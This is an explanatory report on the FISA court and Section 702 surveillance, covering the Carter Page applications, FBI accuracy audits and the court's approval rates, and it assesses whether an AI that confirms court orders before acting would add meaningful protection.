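# The FISA court and Section 702 searches as a model for AI that must confirm a court order

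## The court, the law and the idea of an AI that checks for court orders

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs United States surveillance of foreign governments, terrorist groups and their agents, mainly when the surveillance takes place inside the country or targets Americans. The Act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which sits in Washington and rules in secret on the government's requests. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without asking the court to approve each person. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that collection can continue under existing court orders until March 17, 2027.

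One idea for governing AI in intelligence work is to require an AI system to confirm that a FISA court order covers a surveillance task before carrying it out. How much protection this gives depends on what these orders contain and what agencies have done after getting them.

### Why Congress passed FISA

In 1973 the Senate's Watergate investigation found that the executive branch had used intelligence agencies for domestic operations that may have been unconstitutional. The next year the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists for more than a decade. The Senate responded by creating a select committee chaired by Frank Church of Idaho. The committee interviewed some 800 people and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*.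 It published its final report in April 1976.

*Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the Church Committee's report, found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters and that FBI headquarters alone had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organization, for over 25 years to see whether it had Communist connections, although a report from the first year had already noted the NAACP's "strong tendency" to avoid Communist activities. Under a programme called COINTELPRO, the FBI also worked to disrupt and discredit people it considered a threat to the social order, including Martin Luther King Jr.

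The closest precedent for today's disputes is the past work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes how, from 1945 to 1975, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its Army predecessor copies of millions of international telegrams, an operation codenamed SHAMROCK. In its later years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. The NSA also kept "watch lists". Other agencies sent in names, and the NSA picked out matching messages from the traffic it was already intercepting. It obtained no warrants for SHAMROCK or the watch lists. Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 American names appeared on the list for civil disturbances, some 950 of them from the FBI. The lists led to roughly 2,000 reports from 1969 on (the NSA had destroyed the earlier material).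 The committee found no significant foreign control of American dissidents.

Some checking did take place. The NSA generally left it to the agency that submitted a name to decide whether submitting it was legal. The telegraph companies were more careful, at least at the start. Their lawyers told them in 1945 that the arrangement would be illegal in peacetime, so they asked for the Attorney General's personal assurance of protection. Officials gave them further assurances in 1947 and 1949. The Church Committee found no evidence that the companies ever asked again, though the programme ran for another 26 years. The companies also did not ask whether the NSA was keeping to the foreign targets it had originally wanted, and the NSA never told them that its analysts were reading Americans' telegrams. They were relying on a general approval from a high official, which covered less than what the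 NSA actually did.

Congress also had a legal reason to act. In a 1972 ruling known as the *Keith* case, the Supreme Court suggested that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, might require a judge's warrant for national security investigations. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present* describes FISA as a response to both the committee and that ruling.

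### The judges and the one party they hear

The FISC has eleven judges; Congress raised the number from seven in 2001. All are federal district judges, whom a President nominated and the Senate confirmed to their district courts. The Chief Justice of the United States designates them to serve part-time on the FISC for up to seven years. They must come from at least seven judicial circuits, and at least three must live in or near Washington so that someone is available in emergencies. They take turns, with one judge on duty each week. A three-judge Court of Review sits above the FISC and, as the Federal Judicial Center notes, had no occasion to meet until 2002.

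Normally only the government appears before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). The court points out that judges also hear applications for ordinary search warrants and criminal wiretaps without the suspect present, since a warning would defeat the purpose. But a criminal defendant later gets a chance to find out how the government gathered its information and to contest it. In intelligence cases, the Church Committee observed, people may never suspect that the government has acted against them. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a page by a privacy advocacy group, likewise says that the target neither appears at the hearing nor learns of the order. The target, who is best placed to spot a mistake, therefore usually has no chance to point it out.

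The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has partial substitutes for an opposing party. It can appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer or technical expert who advises it. Companies that receive an order to help with surveillance can also challenge it. Yahoo did so in 2007 and lost. In 2022 a company whose name is still secret challenged a Section 702 directive, and the court changed the directive in the company's favour.

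"Court order" covers two different documents here. An individual order allows surveillance of one named or described target, after a judge finds probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the judge instead reviews a yearly certification from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, along with the procedures that agencies will follow, and does not rule on each target. The text of Section 702, *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* in the U.S. Code, does not require an application for an individual order, and the certification need not identify the specific facilities, such as email accounts, that agencies will monitor. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*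 (2026). The staff of this federal watchdog wrote the report, and a full Board has not voted on it.

### Collecting, searching and passing on

Arguments about Section 702 often go wrong because people use "surveillance" for three separate acts. An invented case keeps them apart.

Dana Cole, an American citizen in Toledo, Ohio, sells second-hand laboratory pumps. A trader in Istanbul writes to ask for a price, and Cole writes back. She doesn't know that NSA analysts suspect the trader of buying parts for another country's missile programme. Her reply reaches a government database in four steps:

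1. An NSA analyst judges that the trader is a foreigner, is outside the United States, and probably has or exchanges foreign intelligence of a kind that a certification covers. Here the subject is weapons proliferation.
2. The NSA selects the trader's email address for collection.
3. The email provider, which has a written directive from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, turns over the trader's messages.
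4. Cole's reply is among them.

No judge looked at the trader's name, and nobody needed a reason to suspect Cole. This is incidental collection, in which the agency acquires an American's communications because the American was in touch with a lawful foreign target. "Incidental" means only that Cole was not the target, since anyone who monitors a trader expects to collect messages from the people he trades with. The agency gets the messages between Cole and the trader, but not her emails to her sister. The U.S. Code also forbids targeting a foreigner abroad when the real purpose is to reach a particular, known person in the United States. Three federal appeals courts have considered incidental collection under Section 702, and all three held that it needs no warrant.

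Cole is a "U.S. person", a category that includes citizens, lawful permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, and groups made up largely of such citizens and residents. A foreign student in Toledo would not be a U.S. person, but Section 702 also bars targeting him while he is in the country. Cole's email is now stored as unminimized data, meaning nobody has yet applied the privacy rules for U.S. persons to it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board describes such data more loosely, as information not yet included in a finished intelligence report.

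Some months later an FBI agent receives a tip about Cole and types her email address into the system. This is a query, which means the use of one or more terms to retrieve unminimized Section 702 data. Because the term identifies a specific American, it is a U.S. person query. The query collects nothing new, but it changes the purpose of the stored email. The government acquired the message to learn about a man in Istanbul, and the agent is now using it to learn about Cole, who is in Ohio.

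The NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can search the data, but only the NSA and the FBI collect it. Their access varies. The FBI sees only the part that relates to national security investigations it has formally opened, which in 2025 came to about 3% of targets. The agent would therefore find Cole's reply only if the trader's messages related to such an investigation.

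The agent might then write a report for another agency. Sharing it is officially called dissemination. The report must generally leave out Cole's identity unless the reader needs it to understand the foreign intelligence or judge its importance. There is an exception for evidence of a crime that goes to law enforcement.

The FISC reviews separate rules for each step: targeting procedures for collecting data, querying procedures for searching it, and minimization procedures for keeping and sharing it. An agency can fully follow one set of rules and still break another. Many of the FBI's violations before 2023, for example, were improper searches of data that the government had collected lawfully.

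Searching became a separate legal subject only recently. The Church Committee divided intelligence work into collection, dissemination and covert action, with no heading for searches of what an agency already held. Congress did not require separate querying procedures until 2018. The NSA's old watch lists had combined collection and searching by using an American's name to pick messages out of a live stream. When the Attorney General questioned their legality in 1973, the NSA's director, Lew Allen, replied that the agency had collected those Americans' messages as "an incidental and unintended act", even though it had been selecting by their names. That defence would fail under Section 702, which forbids intentionally targeting an American. But an FBI agent may still use an American's name to search the stored messages later. For such a search, the U.S. Code normally requires a written justification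 and approval from an FBI supervisor or attorney, but not from a judge.

### The proposal

In this report, a warrant-checking AI is an AI system that carries out a surveillance task only after confirming that a required court order exists and covers the task. The task might be starting collection on an email address, running a query or sending out a report. Such a check is needed partly because human staff sometimes balk, and an AI that simply obeys would not. Balking mattered in the early 1970s, when the federal narcotics bureau decided that it could not legally tap some public telephones in New York and asked the NSA to monitor the international links that carried the calls. The CIA joined in late 1972 but withdrew within months because it concluded that the work was law enforcement, which its charter forbids.

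"Confirming a court order" can involve very different amounts of work. The simplest check is that a FISC judge signed the order, that it is genuine, and that it has not expired. Software could do this reliably if it had access to the court's own records. If it had only an official's statement that an order was in place, it would have to take the official's word, as the telegraph companies did in 1945.

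It is harder for the AI to check whether an order covers the task. If an individual order names the trader's email address, the AI can compare it with the address in the task. The order behind Section 702 collection gives no address to compare. It approves procedures, which the AI would have to apply by deciding whether the trader is a foreigner, whether he is abroad, and whether he is likely to have the right kind of intelligence. Analysts make these judgements about facts, often on little evidence. Even if the AI judged the trader correctly, it would still have to determine whether an FBI agent may search the collected data for Cole, because the order under which the NSA collected her email does not settle that. An AI that ran the query after finding a valid order on file would not have checked whether the order allowed it.

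The proposal leaves it to the court to decide whether an order should be granted. An AI that refused to act whenever it disagreed with a judge would amount to a second court that nobody had appointed. But because the AI doesn't review the judge's decision, it can't distinguish an order the government won with false or incomplete facts from a good one.

The word "required" also matters, because some lawful surveillance starts without an order. In urgent cases the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence may begin Section 702 collection before the court rules, if they send it a certification within seven days. An AI that insisted on an order would block that collection. In Cole's case, the agent's query needs no order of its own under the current statute, so an AI told only to "confirm the court order" would either have nothing to look for or refuse a search that the law allows.

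## Getting an order for one target

The FBI agent who searched for Dana Cole could find only the emails she had exchanged with the trader in Istanbul. To read her emails to her sister as well, the FBI would have to make Cole herself a target, which requires an individual court order because she is American. The procedure for getting one dates from the original 1978 Act, and people often call it "traditional FISA" (House Intelligence Committee, 2023).

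### From the agent's form to the judge

The Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, describes the application process in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The agent first fills out a form, setting out the facts suggesting that Cole is working for a foreign power and explaining why the FBI needs this kind of surveillance. Supervisors and lawyers in the field office and several officials at headquarters must approve the form. A lawyer in the DOJ's National Security Division (NSD) then uses it, and anything else the agent provides, to write the application.

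NSD usually sends the court an advance draft, known as a read copy. The court's legal staff review it, and the NSD lawyer and the agent address any questions before NSD submits the final version.

The agent must also put together a Woods File containing a document to support every factual statement in the application. The FBI adopted these "Woods procedures" in 2001, after the court complained of errors in 75 counterterrorism applications. If the application states that Cole flew to Istanbul in March, the file needs a document such as the airline's record. If a fact came from an informant, the FBI agent who deals with that informant, or another authorized official, must confirm the application's account of the informant's reliability. The case agent signs a form vouching for each statement, and a supervisor reviews the file and signs too.

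The FBI's Director or Deputy Director then certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to obtain foreign intelligence and that normal methods could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General, or one of a few senior officials who can act in that role, approves the application, and NSD files it.

The judge must find probable cause to believe that Cole is an agent of a foreign power and that she is using, or is about to use, the email account. The judge also reviews the privacy rules the government proposes to follow. Because Cole is American, the judge must check that the FBI's certification is not clearly wrong. But the judge doesn't investigate the facts and relies on the government's word for them.

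Probable cause means a reasonable basis for believing something, which is far less than proof. To issue a search warrant in a criminal case, a judge needs probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. Under FISA, probable cause concerns who the target is. A foreign embassy qualifies without any suspicion of a crime. The test for Americans is closer to criminal law, since the Act treats a citizen as an agent of a foreign power mainly for knowingly taking part in spying, sabotage or terrorism that breaks or may break the law. The judge can't base the finding only on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as Cole's political speech. Still, the government doesn't have to show that her emails will contain evidence of a crime.

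The order identifies or describes the target and lists any known accounts or places to monitor. It specifies what kinds of communications the government may collect, how, and for how long. It requires the government to follow the minimization procedures and can direct Cole's email provider to help. An order for an American lasts up to 90 days. To continue monitoring, the government must file a new application that meets the same requirements, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Carter W. Page* explains.

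### The Carter Page orders

Carter Page was an informal foreign-policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI suspected him of working with Russia to influence the election and obtained four orders to surveil him, in October 2016 and in January, April and June 2017. The surveillance lasted about 11 months, and prosecutors never charged him with a crime.

The FBI had first considered seeking an order in August 2016, but government lawyers wanted more evidence that Page was a Russian agent. On September 19 the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. They went back to the lawyers the same day. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), Steele's reports played a "central and essential role" in the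 decision to apply. The FBI had nothing to corroborate his specific allegations about Page.

The review found at least 17 significant errors or omissions. Seven were in the first application, and the FBI repeated them in all three renewals. The renewals added ten more.

In five of the original seven, the FBI had left out facts that weakened its case. For example, it did not disclose that Page had been an approved "operational contact" of another U.S. agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told that agency about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer. The FBI cited those dealings as evidence against him. The other agency had informed the FBI of the relationship in August 2016, two months before the first application. When NSD's lawyer asked about it, the case agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope".

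The FBI also made its sources look more reliable than they were. It told the court that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". His FBI handler said that most of it had not been corroborated and that none of it had been used in a criminal proceeding. The FBI later interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted key claims in the reports. In the second and third renewal applications, the FBI mentioned the interview but not the contradictions, and described the source as "truthful and cooperative".

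Before the last renewal, the FBI official who was to swear to the application wanted a definite answer on whether Page had been a source for the other agency. In a plainly deliberate act, an FBI lawyer added the words "not a source" to that agency's email, and the official signed. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

Four different judges approved the four applications. They had some warning from a footnote in the first application stating that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign. The FBI also reported Page's public denials. But the judges couldn't see the facts the FBI had withheld, and nobody was in court to speak for Page. The senior officials who signed off lacked those facts too, because the investigators hadn't given them to NSD. More of these officials than usual read the first application, but the extra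 signatures added little, since every approval relied on the same agents' account.

The Woods procedures didn't help much, partly because the FBI failed to follow them. The investigators never showed their description of Steele's record to his handler, and they didn't recheck old statements when they renewed the orders. But even if the FBI had followed the procedures carefully, they would have missed much of the problem. A Woods check starts from what is in the application, so it can't reveal what the agents left out. It also doesn't establish whether an informant is right. If an informant tells the FBI that Cole knows where her pumps are going, an accurate record of that conversation passes the check even if she doesn't know.

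On December 9, 2019, the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that it had lacked probable cause for the April and June 2017 applications to surveil Carter Page, "if not earlier", as quoted in the court's *June 2020 FISC Opinion* (2020). That wording left the first two orders in doubt without conceding that they were invalid. The FBI still agreed to sequester, or set aside, everything it had collected under all four orders, according to a filing that the court described. Before the review came out, some people had treated the court's approval as evidence that the applications were sound. FPRI's *The Carter Page FISA Applications* (2018), a commentary from a foreign policy think tank, argued that four separate approvals undercut the claim that the FBI had misled the court.

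People still dispute why the FBI got so much wrong. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no evidence that political bias influenced the decision to seek the orders. It also found no evidence that the case agents had intended to mislead, though it didn't find their explanations satisfactory. When the government settled with Page in 2026, the Justice Department called the investigation "a political sham", according to CBS News' *Trump administration reaches $1.25 million settlement*. That settlement covered only a claim against the government. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to revive Page's suit against former officials, according to Whitehurst's *Supreme Court won't revive ex-Trump aide's suit over secret surveillance* (2026).

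### The audits of 29 other applications

An investigation of a presidential campaign is not typical, so the Inspector General's auditors next looked at other applications. Horowitz (2020) reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The auditors visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 applications targeting U.S. persons from the more than 700 those offices had submitted over five years. They then compared the factual statements in each application with its Woods File.

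The FBI couldn't find the original file for four of the applications, and for three of those it didn't know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 all had problems, with an average of about 20 each and a high of about 65. Some agents said that when they renewed an order they verified only the new facts, against FBI policy.

The FBI and NSD already had plenty of warning. Horowitz also looked at 34 internal accuracy reviews covering 42 applications. The reviews listed about 390 problems, even though field offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would examine. FBI headquarters had never analysed the results for patterns.

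The court ordered the government to work out how serious the errors were. FBI lawyers went through all 29 applications again and also looked for support outside the Woods Files. The Justice Department reported 209 errors in 27 of the applications. The 2021 audit breaks these errors down as follows.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement didn't match its source | 93 | The FBI wrote that the target had returned from a country of concern, but the file pointed to a country on another continent |
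| Wrong date | 42 | November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | The FBI credited information to the target's family member without a record of this |
| Wrong source | 15 | The FBI attributed an informant's report to social media |
| Material error | 4 | The FBI reported a target's support for an organization but not that the remarks were meant to provoke law enforcement |

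The Woods File lacked adequate support for another 209 statements, but the FBI later found that support elsewhere. The FBI also inventoried the files for more than 7,000 applications and found that at least 183 were missing or incomplete.

A "material" error is one that could influence the finding of probable cause. The Justice Department reported two in July 2020 and raised the number to four that October. It maintained that none of the 209 errors undermined a finding of probable cause. A commentary on the national security law site Lawfare likewise called the mistakes mostly technical. The error rate partly supports this view. By the FBI's count, the first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements, and the government reported 64 errors in them, or roughly 2.4%.

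But the government was auditing itself, and FBI field staff tended to understate problems. In 30 cases, they told the auditors that something wasn't an error, and NSD later decided that it was. One field office dismissed an omission as "subjective", but NSD later classified it as material.

The auditors checked whether statements had support. They didn't set out to look for missing facts, which were the main problem in the Page applications, so the audit can't establish how often the FBI misled the court by leaving facts out. The sample also wasn't random, so its error rate can't be applied to the FBI's applications as a whole.

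### What changed

In December 2019 the FBI's Director ordered more than 40 corrective actions. The court appointed an outside adviser, who judged the FBI's plans insufficient, and the government agreed to do more.

Since July 2021, the case agent has normally sworn to the application. Before that, a headquarters official did so, usually without knowing the case in depth. Each application now needs its own Woods File, in electronic form where possible. Supervisors must check every factual statement and attest that NSD has received any information that might cast doubt on probable cause. The attestation is meant to prevent omissions like those in the Page case, but it only works if the people involved recognize which facts matter, and some of the Page investigators said they hadn't.

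NSD stopped telling field offices in advance which applications it would review for accuracy. In May 2020 it also began "completeness reviews", in which its lawyers look for important facts that the FBI left out. It carried out eight of these reviews between August 2020 and February 2021, covering 42 applications. In 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which requires the judge who granted an order to also hear the application to renew it, where practicable.

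It is harder to tell how well these reforms have worked. All 29 applications in the Inspector General's 2021 audit predated them, and the Inspector General closed five of the audit's ten recommendations on publication, based on the new policies. In 2020 the FBI created an Office of Internal Auditing, partly to check FISA applications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) found that this office had always been understaffed, with more than a dozen vacancies, and that the FBI planned to fold it into another division. Outsiders rarely see complete applications. The *Chairman's White Paper*, from the chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, calls the Board's access to nineteen of them a "rare opportunity".

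### What a warrant-checking AI would have found

If a warrant-checking AI had controlled the surveillance of Page, it would have found a genuine, unexpired order at each step, signed by a FISC judge and naming Page. It would have allowed the surveillance for all 11 months. Access to the court's records wouldn't have changed this, because the government conceded the problem only in December 2019, more than two years after the last order expired.

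The AI could still have stopped an agent from monitoring a person or account that the order didn't cover, or from continuing after the 90 days were up. The problems with the Page applications were not of that kind, though.

To catch what was wrong with the application, an AI would have had to compare it with the FBI's own files, including the other agency's message of August 2016, before a judge ruled. That is a different job from confirming an order. The files were also incomplete. For example, FBI officials who went abroad to ask about Steele heard both good and bad things about him and put neither in his informant file.

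An AI would also need to check what happened after a judge signed an order. The FBI agreed to set the Page material aside, but the text of the four orders didn't change, so an AI that checked only the orders would have kept treating the material as available.

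## Whether the court is a rubber stamp

Four different judges approved the Carter Page applications, which critics of the FISC do not find unusual. Between 1979 and 2012, the government made 33,900 requests to the court, and the judges denied 11. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, a 2014 law review essay by Clarke, gives the approval rate as 99.97%.

The court reported no denials for more than two decades. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, a year-by-year table, shows the first four in 2003. The court approved one later the same day, after the government amended the proposed orders, and approved a revised version of another in 2004. In 2002, when the judges attached changes to two applications, the government appealed and the Court of Review reversed the changes.

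Few people outside the field paid attention to these figures until June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the court had approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. "Rubber stamp" then became the standard criticism of the court. The Record reports that some members of Congress, particularly House Republicans, still use the phrase.

Some of the criticism doesn't depend on the numbers. A judge on this court normally hears only the government, in secret, and the court's own lawyers talk to the government's lawyers every day. Until 2009 the court's offices were inside the Justice Department's headquarters. Mondale, Stein and Fisher argued in *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate* (2016) that the court had lost its neutral role in the years after the September 11 attacks. Walter Mondale's view carries some weight because he had served on the Church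 Committee.

### Two counts of the same applications

The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025. Of these, 250 were for electronic surveillance, and the FISA court approved all 250, changing the proposed orders in eight. The same letter includes a different count from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, in which the court received 257 applications and granted only 157 (61%) as the government had proposed them.

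The two counts differ because of the read copy, a draft application that the government must normally submit at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The Justice Department counts only final applications. The Administrative Office also counts changes the court prompted at the draft stage, and it treats a draft as denied if the government dropped it after learning that the court wouldn't approve it. The 2025 totals differ by three, the same number of applications that the Administrative Office lists as denied in full.

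Congress has required these fuller figures since 2015. They appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The table covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both, but leaves out Section 702 certifications and some smaller categories.

| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
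|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 (69%) | 353 (26%) | 47 | 24 |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 (68%) | 80 (25%) | 16 | 7 |
| 2023 | 329 | 243 (74%) | 71 (22%) | 13 | 1 |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 (74%) | 64 (21%) | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 (32%) | 15 | 3 |

One application was still pending at the end of 2023 and another at the end of 2024, so those rows don't quite add up.

"Denied in part" means that the judge approved some targets, accounts or methods but not others. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, "modified" can mean that the judge corrected the description of the target, tightened the privacy rules, shortened the surveillance, or just required an extra report. Some of these changes protect the person under surveillance much more than others, but the published totals don't separate them.

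The figures are also hard to compare across years. iNFOnews' *US surveillance court denied few monitoring requests in 2016* (2017) reported that the court denied nine of 1,752 applications of all kinds in 2016, the first full year of the new count. The next year it denied 26 of 1,614, according to Law & Crime. Some news reports called this a record, but emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018) pointed out that nobody had published a count of abandoned drafts for most of the court's history, so the claim could not be verified.

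The biggest change in the table is the fall in applications, which in 2025 were less than a fifth of the 2017 number. The annual reports don't explain the drop. If the government had stopped sending its weakest cases, that would be an improvement, but it might not change the approval rate.

### The judges' answer

Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, replied to the critics in two letters to Congress that described how the court handles a read copy. The staff lawyer who reviews it usually phones the Justice Department with questions and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The staff lawyer then passes the judge's preliminary view to the government, which can add information, change its request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. Any hearing includes the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from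 the agency who can testify about the facts.

Walton reported that from July to September 2013, 24.4% of the matters submitted to the court were substantively changed because of the court's questions or actions, not counting corrections of typing errors. He acknowledged that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology news site, that the figure was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of pushback the court was giving. The later data address only part of this objection. They support Walton's claim that his three months were typical, since the court modified between 21% and 32% of applications in the years shown above. But they cover less than Walton's figure, which included changes to the information that the government had provided. The Administrative Office counts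 only changes to the proposed orders, so if a staff lawyer's questions led the FBI to add evidence for probable cause and the order stayed the same, the application counts as granted without modification. The public therefore can't tell how often the court found the evidence too weak.

Walton also wrote that the government sometimes withheld an application, often after hearing that a judge wouldn't approve it. Later figures suggest that this is rare. The "denied in full" column, which includes such cases, totals 11 out of 1,218 applications from 2022 to 2025. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the column leaves out drafts that the government dropped after difficult questions but before the court indicated it would deny them.

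So the court does more than sign what it receives. But its staff work from the government's draft, so their review, like a Woods check, can miss what the FBI left out. The Page applications went through this kind of review too. Suppose the FBI applies to monitor Dana Cole and leaves out that she herself reported the Istanbul trader to customs officials. A staff lawyer might ask about an informant the draft mentions, but nothing in the draft would prompt a question about the customs report.

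### Criminal wiretaps have the same approval rate

Clarke argues that the FISA court's approval rate is no evidence against it, because judges also approve nearly every request for a criminal wiretap. They approved 99.93% of the 50,419 requests that state and federal agencies made between 1968 and 2012. Walton made a similar comparison in his letters, noting that only five of 13,593 wiretap requests from 2008 to 2012 had failed.

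Judges also approve most requests in other procedures where they hear only one side. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for warrants that let police search a place and tell the owner later. Outside law enforcement, Connecticut judges granted about 90% of the requests for domestic abuse restraining orders that they heard without the other side present.

Clarke argues that almost all applications succeed because the government chooses which cases to bring. Preparing an application takes time, and losing one embarrasses lawyers who will face the same judges again, so they have little reason to file one they expect to lose. After tens of thousands of requests, they know what the court accepts, and in doubtful cases the court tells them in advance how it is leaning.

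The wiretap figures refute the simplest version of the criticism. One scholar wrote in 2007 that the government's success rate in the FISA court was unparalleled in any other American court, and it wasn't. Clarke also uses the figures against James Carr, a former FISC judge, who attributed the approvals to FISA's low standard of probable cause. If that were the reason, wiretap requests, which have to meet a higher standard, should fail more often, and they don't.

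But the comparison with criminal wiretaps can't show that the court is doing its job well. Judges may be too trusting whenever they hear only one side, which Clarke calls credible. Criminal defendants can also try to have wiretap recordings excluded at trial, a later check that FISA orders mostly lack.

Clarke's explanation also fits both a strict court and a lax one. Lawyers who know a court is lax will send it weaker applications, and the court will approve those too. The lawyers can also only screen out weaknesses they know about, as the Page case showed.

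### What an approval rate can't show

An approval rate alone doesn't show how careful a court is. Suppose a careful court receives 1,000 applications, of which 10 are defective, meaning that the full facts don't justify an order. It catches all 10 and approves the other 990. A lax court also receives 1,000 applications, but 100 are defective. It catches 10 and approves 990. Both courts approve 99% of applications, but the lax court has issued 90 bad orders and the careful court has issued none.

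In general, let *d* be the share of applications that are defective and *c* the share of the defective ones that the court catches. If it never rejects a sound application, then:

approval rate = 1 − *d* × *c*

For the careful court, *d* is 1% and *c* is 100%. For the lax court, *d* is 10% and *c* is 10%. The product is the same, and no amount of study of the approval rate will separate the two numbers. What matters to the people under surveillance is the share of approved orders that are bad:

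bad orders among those approved = *d* × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *d* × *c*)

That comes to zero for the careful court and about 9% for the lax one. An AI that checks for a warrant would carry out the bad orders as well as the good ones.

The real court's approval rate is even harder to interpret, because the court usually asks the government to fix an application rather than rejecting it. If the careful court had sent back its 10 defective applications and the government had properly repaired them, its approval rate would have been 100%, higher than the lax court's.

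The modification rate has a similar weakness. The court modified 21% of applications in 2024 and 32% in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, the government's drafts may have become worse, or the FBI may have made more unusual requests.

### Outside advisers

In 2013 the court had no formal way to invite an outsider to argue against the government. Congress created one in 2015. Since then, if an application raises a new or significant question of law, the court must appoint an amicus from a list it has already chosen, unless it finds that an appointment isn't appropriate. It may also appoint one in any other case. In 2024 RISAA required the court to appoint an amicus whenever it reviews a Section 702 certification or the accompanying procedures, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The court normally has to rule on them within 60 days.

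An amicus can see the application or certification, relevant earlier rulings, and any other material the court considers relevant to the job. Seeing classified material requires a security clearance, and the government doesn't have to hand over anything legally privileged. The amicus has no general right to go through the FBI's case files, so would have trouble discovering a fact the FBI had left out. The amicus also doesn't represent the target.

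The court rarely appoints an amicus. It appointed none in 2017, although it told the government in three matters that it was considering doing so. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted four appointments in 2022, and the court found once that year that an appointment wasn't appropriate. The court made no appointments in 2023 and seven in 2024, shared among five people. Some of the 2024 appointments resulted from RISAA. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the court had appointed an amicus for every Section 702 submission from RISAA's passage through the 2025 certifications.

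These advisers can affect the outcome of a case. In 2025 the government proposed collecting intelligence on the international drug trade under Section 702. The amici worried about how this would affect travel vetting, in which the NSA searches its data for information about foreigners who want to enter the United States. With more drug-related collection, those searches would probably turn up more information about Americans. The court addressed the concern in its ruling, and the government responded by tightening its limits on sharing what the searches found about Americans. The outside adviser who criticized the FBI's reform plans after the Page affair was also an amicus.

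In another case the adviser's influence is less clear. The FBI applied for an individual order to use a new surveillance technique, which is still classified. The court appointed an amicus and refused the application in January 2025. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), the government hadn't shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the accounts or places it wanted to monitor. ODNI's announcement doesn't describe the amicus's arguments, so it is hard to know whether the judge would have ruled the same way without an amicus. The refusal is still evidence against the view that the court approves whatever the FBI wants.

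These cases all raise a question about law or policy. An amicus is well placed to argue that a technique goes beyond the statute or that a privacy rule is too loose. Ordinary applications against one person depend mostly on facts, and the court rarely appoints an amicus for them. The Page applications, which raised no obvious new legal question, wouldn't have triggered the requirement.

RISAA also allowed congressional leaders and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees to attend the court's proceedings, or to send staff. The Justice Department's rules for these visits forbid taking notes and limit what observers may discuss with colleagues. In November 2025 the top Republican and the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to the Attorney General to object to the rules. Even with looser rules, observers couldn't argue against an application.

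### Better ways to test the court

The most useful number would be the share of approved orders that the court would have refused if it had known everything the FBI knew. Auditors could estimate it by comparing a random sample of approved applications with the FBI's entire case file for each, including material the agents hadn't cited.

The sample wouldn't have to be large. If auditors drew 50 of the lax court's 990 approved applications, the chance of finding no bad ones would be under 1%. Fifty applications would have been about a fifth of the government's final filings in 2025. The Justice Department's completeness reviews already look for missing facts, but there the department is checking its own lawyers' applications. An inspector general or an amicus with full access would be a more convincing auditor.

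With the presiding judge's agreement, auditors could also measure the catch rate directly by adding a few invented applications with known defects to the normal flow and counting how many the staff and judges noticed. This would work best for weak evidence and errors of law, and less well for omissions.

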